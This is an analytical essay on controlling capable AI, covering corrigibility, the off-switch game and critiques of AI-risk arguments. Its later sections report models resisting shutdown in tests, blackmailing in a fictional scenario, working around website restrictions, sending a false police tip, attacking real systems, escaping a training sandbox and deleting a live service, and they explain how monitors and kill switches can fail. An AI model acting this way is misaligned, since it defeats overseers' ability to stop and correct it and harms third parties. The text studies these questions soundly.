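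Control changes most when a system resists it. A faulty thermostat does not adapt when its owner tries to repair it. If a system did adapt, its countermoves would add to the disturbances people must handle, and by Ashby's law people would need a greater variety of responses.

### One failure in a hundred

Suppose that each deployment of a system has a 1% chance of failing badly. In 100 deployments, the expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1. If people can repair the damage, they can expect about one accident and one lesson. If a single failure is final, what matters is the chance of having none:

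0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 37%. To raise it to 99%, engineers would have to cut the risk per deployment a hundredfold, to about 0.01%. That might not be worth the cost for a product whose failures are cheap to repair.

A trial period could hardly prove that the risk of an irreversible catastrophe was low enough. A system that fails in 1% of trials has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure, so a clean record over 100 trials is weak evidence of safety. To be 95% confident that the risk was below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Realistic trials could also cause the catastrophe, so engineers would have to rely largely on simulations, partial tests and an understanding of how the system works.

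The calculation assumes that each deployment fails or succeeds independently. In practice, 100 copies of the same AI model share their flaws. In the most extreme case, there might be a 1% chance that the design contains a fatal flaw that makes every copy fail. The expected number of failures would still be one, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 99%. For repairable failures, shared flaws are worse than independent ones, because all the copies may fail before anyone has learned from the first failure.

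The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same. If engineers learned enough from each safe deployment to make the next one 10% less risky, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be about 90%, however many deployments followed. If each new system were more capable and harder to control, the risk could rise instead. The 37% figure is therefore not a forecast for AI. But even a small constant risk becomes intolerable if people keep taking it. With a 1% risk each time, the chance of getting through 500 deployments without a catastrophe is below 1%.

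### The argument that AI could be such a system

Concern that AI could cause a permanent catastrophe is almost as old as the computer. The argument has four premises:

1. People may build AI systems that are more capable than they are.
2. These systems may have the wrong aims.
3. People may be unable to interfere in time.
4. The result may be permanent.

The argument requires all four, so the catastrophe it describes cannot be more likely than the least likely of them. The argument can still justify precautions even if the catastrophe is unlikely, because so much is at stake.

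### More capable machines

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes this passage in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Wiener (1960) thought in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a machine could be dangerous because it was faster than people, even if it was no more intelligent. He pointed to draughts programs that could clearly beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

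Narayanan and Kapoor object that the danger depends on power, which people have always increased by using tools. They don't think it is useful to call an AI system more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. Machines far outperform people at chess, where speed matters, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important tasks to be like chess. For example, they predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The success of AI systems at raising donations is some evidence against that prediction but does not refute it, since people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out.

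The comparison with people helped by AI also assumes that the AI does what they want. An army with loyal allies is stronger than the allies alone, but it loses that advantage if the allies change sides.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticise the academic case for existential risk from AI after reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers, in which they found many bold claims with little support. Many of the papers tied loss of control to machines becoming conscious or sentient, and one proposed that AI would develop motivations once it became aware of its "own mortality". The criticism of those papers is fair, but Wiener's and Russell's warnings do not depend on consciousness. Russell's warning applies to any machine that chooses actions to achieve an objective. A weak literature leaves the risk unproven, and Bareis and colleagues accept that nobody can prove or disprove such predictions.

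### Wrong aims

Turing gave a reason to expect that people will give machines the wrong aims. In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, he said that people who give a machine its orders do not necessarily know what the consequences will be (Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). Wiener imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. Its owner could go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Bostrom described an extreme case of the same mistake, in which someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer, killing the person who asked.

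In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly. For example, he argues that a feed designed to maximise clicks will learn to change its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. Evidence about the harm feeds do is still disputed, but the example shows how a system could pursue a simple target in a way nobody asked for.

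Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system that took orders so literally would never gain much power. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones. This is a good answer to Bostrom's example, since a machine that misunderstood a request so badly would probably misunderstand many smaller ones first.

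Test results are less convincing when the important task differs from anything people can safely test. Wiener gave the example of a machine that learns when to launch a nuclear war. It could not learn from real wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before there had been enough of them, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what its country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country to win on points.

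A system might also behave well while people test it and differently once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading AI models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a model's internal workings, using other AI systems to detect deception, and adding defences outside the model. Their reply to the worry about wrong aims depends on how well these methods work, because passing a test is weak evidence of how a system will behave later if it can tell that it is being tested.

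### Interfering in time

Wiener compared the supervisor of a fast machine to a driver who sees a wall too late to stop. People might eventually understand everything the machine did, but only long after it had finished. He also distinguished the power to act from the information needed to use it. Some patients with a nervous disorder have healthy muscles but cannot stand, because they cannot sense their body's position. Similarly, an off switch is not much use to someone who doesn't know when to press it.

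Russell adds that a capable machine with a fixed objective could be expected to acquire resources and resist interference, because being stopped would prevent it from achieving the objective. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to let people switch them off.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people will usually have time to correct mistakes, because new technology spreads slowly. Even after a breakthrough, companies have to develop products, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric power for almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because companies could expand each round of testing only as quickly as safety allowed.

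Early use can also expose errors that tests have missed. A program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to treat an existing antibiotic prescription as one sign of sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this ordinary kind of corrective control to keep working as AI becomes more capable.

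Their evidence is good for uses of AI that require organisations to change. They acknowledge several ways their optimism could prove wrong. A company could be so powerful that its mistake brought down civilisation before the market punished it. An AI agent could escape and copy itself, though they consider this risk speculative. Regulators could also fail to keep up with adoption. Their analysis excludes military AI.

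In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the argument from slow adoption concerns jobs and the economy. Slow adoption does not protect against deliberate misuse or an AI system that has escaped from its developer, because neither an attacker nor an escaped system needs to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Against these dangers, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. They concede that many hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are now poorly defended.

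Other critics reject the historical comparison. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can safely control it without aligning it. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* points out that AI is not similar to earlier technologies just because its effects are gradual at first. Anthropic's switch from human approval to automatic checks shows that a software change can spread quickly, though Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they recommend such checks.

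Slow adoption gives people time to correct a problem, but that time is of little use unless people notice the problem and someone with authority acts. Robodebt's victims complained for years. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that with social media, market pressure was not enough and regulators were slow, partly because harm was hard to trace to a particular product.

Several defences are safer than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each deployment has a 1% chance of a failure, which becomes a catastrophe only if it gets past three defences that each stop 90% of failures. If the defences are independent, the risk of catastrophe per deployment falls to 0.001%, and the chance of getting through 100 deployments without one rises to 99.9%. But a system that works against its overseers may look for a weakness that all three defences share. If whatever beats one defence also beats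 the others, the three stop no more failures than one would, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe over 100 deployments falls to about 90%.

### Permanence

Bostrom concludes that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because people would have no opportunity to learn from the error. Before the first atomic bomb test, for example, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Scientists had no earlier atomic explosion to learn from, so they had to rely on theory. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people have to decide based on what they know.

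Narayanan and Kapoor would call that risk speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic AI misalignment in the same category. They also reject attempts to estimate its probability, because they see no set of similar past events or precise model to base an estimate on.

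This argument strongly supports doing research before taking the risk, as the astronomers could, but it gives little reason to treat the risk as a low priority. Suppose there is a 50% chance that deploying a system carries no risk of catastrophe and a 50% chance that it carries a 2% risk each time. The average risk is still 1%, and the chance of getting through 100 deployments is about 57%. That is better than the 37% chance with a known 1% risk each time, but few people would accept a 43% chance of catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the right ones for AI, but that uncertainty is no reason to assume the risk is low.

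*Governing Boring Apocalypses* questions whether an existential outcome requires a single fatal error. Such outcomes could also arise from interacting social, cultural and natural processes, many of which might not seem like global catastrophic risks on their own. During a slow loss of human influence, for example, people would have many chances to correct smaller errors. Although people cannot learn from the last error, they can learn from earlier ones that resemble it, so Bostrom's claim is too strong if it means that ordinary correction has no role.

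Prevention can also create risks. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to react quickly to surprises instead of trying to prevent all harm. This is usually sensible when the harm is bounded. They warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave society exposed if one of those companies failed. But they admit that some measures they favour, such as publishing models for anyone to use, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A government unsure which danger is greater cannot fully guard against both.

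### Cases between the two

Many automated systems can do more harm than a video feed but could not end civilisation. Algorithms that trade shares, for example, act much faster than any human supervisor. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and largely recovered the same day, and automated trading probably played a part. The crash was costly but endurable, so the authorities could learn from it. They introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Corrective control was enough for the market as a whole, but within each trading day the safeguard has to be preventive.

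The harm a faulty power-grid program can do before people correct it depends partly on how much of the grid it controls. If it blacks out one town for an hour, engineers can restore the supply and fix the fault. If the same program runs the grids of a whole continent, one flaw could black them all out together, and hospitals, water pumps and communications would begin to fail while engineers tried to restart the grids. This would probably not be an existential catastrophe, but many people could die before power was restored. Operators can keep most failures correctable by using different programs in different regions, limiting what each program may do, and keeping staff who can run the grid by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar division of labour in nuclear reactors, where narrow automated tools handle the fastest tasks and people control the system as a whole.

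An autonomous weapon requires preventive control even if it is not very intelligent and never resists an order. The person it wrongly kills cannot appeal or opt out, and an enemy may fire back before anyone has investigated. A small drone's short range and few hours of battery life limit the harm to everyone else, and an army can withdraw the model after a mistake, although it should have prevented the mistake. The harm from a system that could launch nuclear weapons has no such limit. Bostrom warned that large arsenals on hair-trigger alert carry a significant risk of accidental war, a danger that existed before advanced AI.

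## Whether people can control a system more capable than themselves

People can control someone who is better at a task than they are. The organisers of a chess tournament could not beat the grandmasters who play in it, but they decide who plays and when, and they can disqualify a cheat. Control becomes much harder when the more capable party can interfere with the means of control, as a grandmaster could if she ran the clocks and wrote the rules. A highly capable AI system might be in that position, because the switches and monitors used to control it depend on software and on people it can talk to.

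### Limiting what a system can do and shaping what it pursues

Bostrom divided methods of control into two groups. Capability control limits the harm a system can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet, giving it an off switch, or installing a tripwire that stops it when it does something forbidden. Motivational control shapes what the system pursues, so that it would do no harm even without those limits. An employer uses both methods by locking employees out of the safe and hiring honest ones.

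*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) reports that researchers generally agree that capability control, which limits what a system can do, is at best a temporary measure against a superintelligent system. Motivational control, which shapes what a system pursues, could last longer, but people cannot easily tell whether it has worked. The two are most useful together, because limits protect people while they find out what the system pursues. An off switch depends on both, since it is meant to limit the system but works only if the system leaves it alone or cannot reach it.

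### Corrigibility

A system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or evading them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four minimum conditions. A corrigible system:

- tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to change it or turn it off;
- does not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the fault;
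- keeps itself correctable as it changes, and builds only new systems that are corrigible too.

A system with a fixed goal can fail these conditions even without a survival instinct because, in Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, objects that a machine with no concept of its own existence will not protect itself unless someone has also told it to let nothing obstruct its goal. This is true of a chess program, which doesn't try to stop anyone from unplugging it. But developers who reward a system for finishing tasks despite obstacles might train it to act as if it had been given that instruction, even if no one wrote it.

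Soares and colleagues showed why it is hard to make a system accept shutdown by rewarding it. Suppose a system expects 10 points for finishing its task, and its designers give it 4 points for shutting down when someone presses a button. It would lose 6 points if the button were pressed, so it has a reason to prevent that. If the designers give it 15 points instead, it would gain 5, so it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. At 10 points it is indifferent, but then it has no reason to repair a broken button, and the designers would have to adjust the reward whenever the system's expected score for the task changed.

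Penalizing a system for deception or for blocking its shutdown button doesn't remove its incentive to resist. The system would still benefit from influencing its programmers in ways that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil. They wanted a system with no reason to resist, but none of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

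The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved a more general result. Under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses the button will reliably try to stop people from pressing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the proof leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds in the street, but drops it when told to. A request could change an agent's preference in the same way, because the agent cares about people's wishes or because the request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful.

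### The off-switch game

That second possibility is the basis of a model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has one action in mind and moves first. It can:

1. act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling its off switch;
2. propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off;
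3. switch itself off.

Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to a human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot defers to a human who always knows whether the action is good or bad, she allows it when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best if it leaves its off switch working, because the human will use it only when that improves the result.

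Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds in general when the human is faultless. The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is the smaller of two quantities:

advantage = min(chance of good × size of benefit, chance of bad × size of harm)

In the example this is min(6, 8) = 6. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks both cases are possible. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off, since doing so would lose the chance of a good action.

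Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She then allows the good action with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*, and deferring is worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

This beats switching off as long as *e* is below about 43%. But if the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 8.5, while deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. Deferring is now better only if the human errs less than about 9.5% of the time. The limit keeps falling as the robot becomes more confident:

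| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01*e* | 0.2% |

A robot therefore defers less to a human as it becomes more confident. This is sometimes desirable, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. But it is dangerous when the robot's confidence is misplaced. Suppose the true chance of a good result is 60%, but the robot estimates it at 99% and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot will act at once, for a true average result of −2, when deferring would have averaged 5.3. The robot cannot distinguish this case from the toddler's,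 because it is equally confident in both.

Deferring to people hurts a confident robot mostly when they stop good actions. In the 95% case, a human who always blocked the action would lose the robot an expected 9.5 points by stopping good actions and save it an expected 1 point by stopping bad ones. A supervisor who approves everything gives the robot no reason to disable the switch, but she also has no control over the robot.

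The model is least reassuring for very capable systems. As a system improves, its confidence will tend to rise, often justifiably, while people become worse at judging its proposals, and both changes weaken its incentive to defer to them. Designers could make the system less confident than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, and that its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

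### Objections to the game

The model assumes that the robot already aims at what is best for the human. Russell builds this assumption into three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it ultimately learns about them from human behaviour. Making a machine follow these principles is a large part of the problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the result requires the machine to have well-founded uncertainty about the goal and a correct model of the humans who reveal it. In the game, a system that treats its goal as settled has no reason to defer to humans.

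A machine's uncertainty can also be about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by showing their dissatisfaction. The machine is unsure what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because its uncertainty doesn't cover whether inner satisfaction was the right goal.

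Another problem, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the robot in the game can learn only from the human's decision. Suppose that the robot in the 60% case could disable the switch, learn for certain whether the action is good, and then decide. That would be worth 6 to the robot, while deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*, so even a tiny chance of human error would make disabling the switch the better choice. A capable system would often have other ways to learn what people want, such as reading what they have written.

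Later work has made the model more general without removing these difficulties. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the original's convenient assumptions about beliefs and errors, which it calls typically unrealistic, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier reformulation in which the robot never learns the human's preferences. Russell also lists two unsolved problems: how a machine should weigh several people's interests, and how to keep it from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

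The game is still a valuable counterexample to the claim that any rational machine must resist being switched off, and it identifies what must be true of a machine that doesn't resist. It does not show that developers know how to build such a machine.

### Yampolskiy's case against full control

Yampolskiy's example of the car that obeys every order literally is part of a wider argument that nobody could fully control an advanced AI without giving up safety. He distinguishes four kinds of control by how the car responds to "Please stop the car!":

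- **Explicit control:** it stops immediately, wherever it is.
- **Implicit control:** it uses common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- **Aligned control:** it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- **Delegated control:** it waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it believes a workout would do the passenger good.

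Yampolskiy argues that explicit control is unsafe and can never be complete, since no system can carry out the order "Disobey!" Obeying the order would mean disobeying it, and vice versa. Delegated control leaves the decisions to the machine. He argues that even a machine that did what people would want if they were wiser would be serving imaginary people whose values could differ greatly from ours. Implicit and aligned control lie between these two and give up some control for some safety. None of the four types can guarantee both control and safety.

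This is partly right. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) argues more modestly that control is not enough for safety, because people often make unsafe choices themselves, and a system that obeys everyone will also obey a murderer.

The paradox falls well short of proving Yampolskiy's claim. Employees can't carry out the order "Disobey!" either, yet employers still control their staff. Chin and colleagues define control in terms of goals that people can plausibly attain, so an impossible order can't test whether someone has control.

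Yampolskiy also concludes from the lack of a perfect guarantee that the control problem "is not solvable", arguing that partial safety is worthless when humanity's existence is at stake. But partial safety matters a great deal, since a hundredfold cut in risk made catastrophe unlikely instead of probable in the earlier calculation for 100 deployments. Yampolskiy himself accepts that a system that trades some capability for more control could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that catastrophe is almost guaranteed without an effective safety programme, and he offers no comparable proof of that claim.

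Yampolskiy also cites Conant and Ashby's theorem that controlling a system requires a model of it, and argues that people cannot model a superintelligence. But the model can be as simple as a thermostat's. People would only have to model the behaviour that affects their goals, which may be feasible for a system with a few permitted actions and hopeless for one that can do anything on the internet. Yampolskiy deliberately analyses the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. His argument is a good reason not to build one on the assumption that someone will find a way to control it, but it has little bearing on weaker systems.

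### Control without outthinking the system

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people do not have to outthink a system to control it. They describe AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they expect controlling it to become a larger part of people's jobs.

A spending limit shows how this could work. If an agent can spend at most £100 a day, it cannot lose more than that of its owner's money each day, however clever it is. In Ashby's terms, the limit reduces the variety of disturbances, so the owner needs fewer responses. She doesn't have to understand why the agent chose a particular supplier, just as the tournament organisers don't have to understand a grandmaster's moves.

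Narayanan and Kapoor's reply works only if the limit holds. An agent that can persuade an accountant to raise the limit, or find a flaw in the payment software, can get around it. Limits also make a system less useful, so people who want more from it will press for exceptions. *AI is not normal technology* notes that Narayanan and Kapoor say their account of how people and AI would divide the work does not apply to superintelligent AI, a concept they consider incoherent as people usually understand it. Their reply is strong for systems that stay within their limits, but it does not answer Yampolskiy about systems that could not be kept within them.

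### Tests in which models resisted shutdown

Some evidence on whether AI systems resist shutdown comes from artificial tests. In the best-known case, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 pm. The model threatened to expose the affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that blackmail and similar misconduct occurred in up to 96% of the tested scenarios.

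According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and said that newer models no longer behave this way. That is progress, but only on a scenario the developers knew about. In later case studies, Anthropic described agents that altered records, hid a change to some code or coached a human who was standing in for them.

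Thorstad examines a more systematic study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen leading models worked through a list of maths problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, they were told that the next use of the command would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

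Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When told to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. When told that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted in 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, by continuing to request the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they gave the models a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

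The models were probably trying to finish the task they had been given. Their behavior doesn't look like a drive to survive, because a model with such a drive should have resisted more when it learned it was about to be replaced. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the outcome, that this was one study of one task, and that the persistent resistance came mostly from one model.

Thorstad is right that this is far from evidence that future systems would resist shutdown to carry on with a catastrophe. But the critics' explanation is only partly reassuring, because an emergency stop should work even if the person using it has not explained herself well. Resistance in 2% of runs would also be far too much if shutdown were the last defence against an irreversible mistake.

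Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They judged the evidence for self-preservation and for strategic deception "weakly plausible", and the evidence on whether AI can copy itself and spread "speculative", because two studies had conflicting results. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study had high external validity, which would give good grounds to expect the same behaviour outside the laboratory.

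Uuk and colleagues also point out that the studies they chose may overstate the danger, because striking results attract attention. But the studies may understate it too, because they covered models only up to mid-2025, which are much weaker than today's, and because no responsible researcher can test the most dangerous behaviour under fully realistic conditions.

How much evidence people should demand depends partly on what they give up by taking precautions. Thorstad discusses a training method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that makes an agent indifferent to how long it runs, so that it has no reason to avoid shutdown. In their small grid worlds, the agent picks the length of its run at random and then collects as many coins as it can in that time. If a short run yields one coin and a long one ten, it averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would choose the long run and get ten.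 Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax". Monitoring also takes computing power, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives one company's figure. An overhead of 20% would be hard to justify for a video feed, but reasonable for a system that might do permanent harm.

### Unintended actions on real websites

In 2026, AI companies began to report incidents outside the laboratory. Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes cases where its Claude models acted on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) lists examples including exploiting basic software flaws, submitting forms and getting past limits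 on access to public data. One model sent a police department a false tip about a murder.

Anthropic called the impact minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. It had relied partly on the models to respect other people's restrictions. When that failed, it used capability control, which limits what a system is able to do.

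An earlier Anthropic assessment covered more serious incidents, in which models that were supposed to attack practice targets attacked real systems. Anthropic judged their actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. But when the researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model still attacked, though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely.

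This fits the shutdown tests rather well. In both, the models seem to have put finishing a task ahead of a limit on how to finish it, with little sign that they wanted power or survival for its own sake. That makes the incidents less sinister but not harmless, because a system that treats restrictions as obstacles to its task may come to treat an off switch the same way. The false tip also shows how slowly people can notice a mistake. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

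### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

OpenAI's experience in the same months is the most detailed public test of whether a developer can stop its own systems. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some development for two weeks, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes as the company's first pause over safety. An unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, at which OpenAI's policy required a pause. The company had also disclosed that its agents had attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face, and it improved its security.

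The improvements were not enough, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). On 20 September, a research model got past the restrictions on its training environment and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In the same week, it disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one case the agents reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as problems emerged.

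The September escape tested each step of the control loop. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. Sensing therefore worked, with some delay, but the kill switch failed at the last step, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

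OpenAI has since addressed that step. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Discovering a problem takes much longer. If an agent took one action a second and the alarm took about 18 minutes, as it did in September, the agent could take about 1,080 actions before a reviewer heard of the problem and another 35 after she ordered a halt. Earlier detection would therefore help much more than a faster switch, as would making the actions in between less harmful. OpenAI has limited the possible harm by running frontier training without live internet access, and it has its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses.

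A halt order can stop a system that is still running on its developer's computers, but it cannot take back a message the system has sent or recover a copy that has left those computers. It can therefore help prevent an irreversible catastrophe only if the alarm comes before the step that cannot be undone.

Microsoft also wants to build the limit into its models' own priorities. Its draft code of conduct for them ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements conflict with the behaviour in the maths tests and on the government websites. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

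## Losing control without a machine taking it

People can lose control of something without anything else gaining it. When a flood cuts off a town, the residents lose control of their food supply, but the river doesn't gain it. Chin and colleagues argue that AI can similarly disrupt people's ability to set and achieve goals without gaining control of anything itself.

They add that control always belongs to a particular party and applies at a particular level. A driver who skids loses control of the car for a second but may still get to work on time. One party can gain control at another's expense, as when a government uses AI to silence its critics, but several parties can also lose control at once. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the AI model services that businesses bought. A fault at one of them could disrupt thousands of customers, and the supplier would be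 harmed too.

### Individuals, organisations and humanity

An individual can lose control by losing a skill. Chin and colleagues describe experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant until the researchers removed it without warning. They then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant, and gave up more often. The sudden removal may explain part of the gap. Losing the skill matters little to someone who will always have a computer at hand, just as few people now need long multiplication, but it matters more to someone who has to notice when the computer is wrong.

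AI's effect on people's skills depends on how they use it. In Randazzo and colleagues' study of management consultants, those who had AI both do the analysis and judge it gained no new skills, while those who used it only for selected parts of a task got better in their own field.

Chin and colleagues give Amazon's cloud computing business as an example of an organisation losing control. By their account, in December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment of a tool called Cost Explorer, which led to an outage of more than 13 hours. Amazon lost control of a service it was selling and customers could not use it, while the agent gained nothing. Amazon still controlled its business as a whole and could restore the service. After further failures in March 2026, it disputed that its AI tools were to blame.

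No institution sets humanity's goals, but humanity sometimes completes a control loop, as when scientists noticed that the ozone layer was thinning and governments banned the chemicals responsible. Noticing such dangers depends on research. AI has made papers much easier to write but not to check, and Chin and colleagues report that low-quality papers have overwhelmed moderators. In 2025, arXiv, a server where researchers share papers before publication, began requiring survey articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review before being posted. Chin and colleagues see a similar problem in the courts, where AI has made fake evidence easy to produce but not to check.

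Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that flooding can do harm even if every document is genuine. Officials who read public comments on a proposed rule often take a well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares and made an effort. Once anyone can produce such a letter in a minute, officials may misjudge what the public wants, even though nobody has cheated and no AI system has misbehaved.

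### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Officials and moderators can still change their procedures when this happens. A more serious loss would weaken people's ability to make such corrections at all. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that it could become permanent even if no AI system seeks power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

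1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they could not run without people.
2. AI makes people less necessary, and companies and states that keep relying on them fall behind their competitors.
3. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people have less leverage over them.
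4. A loss of influence in one domain makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
5. People may end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

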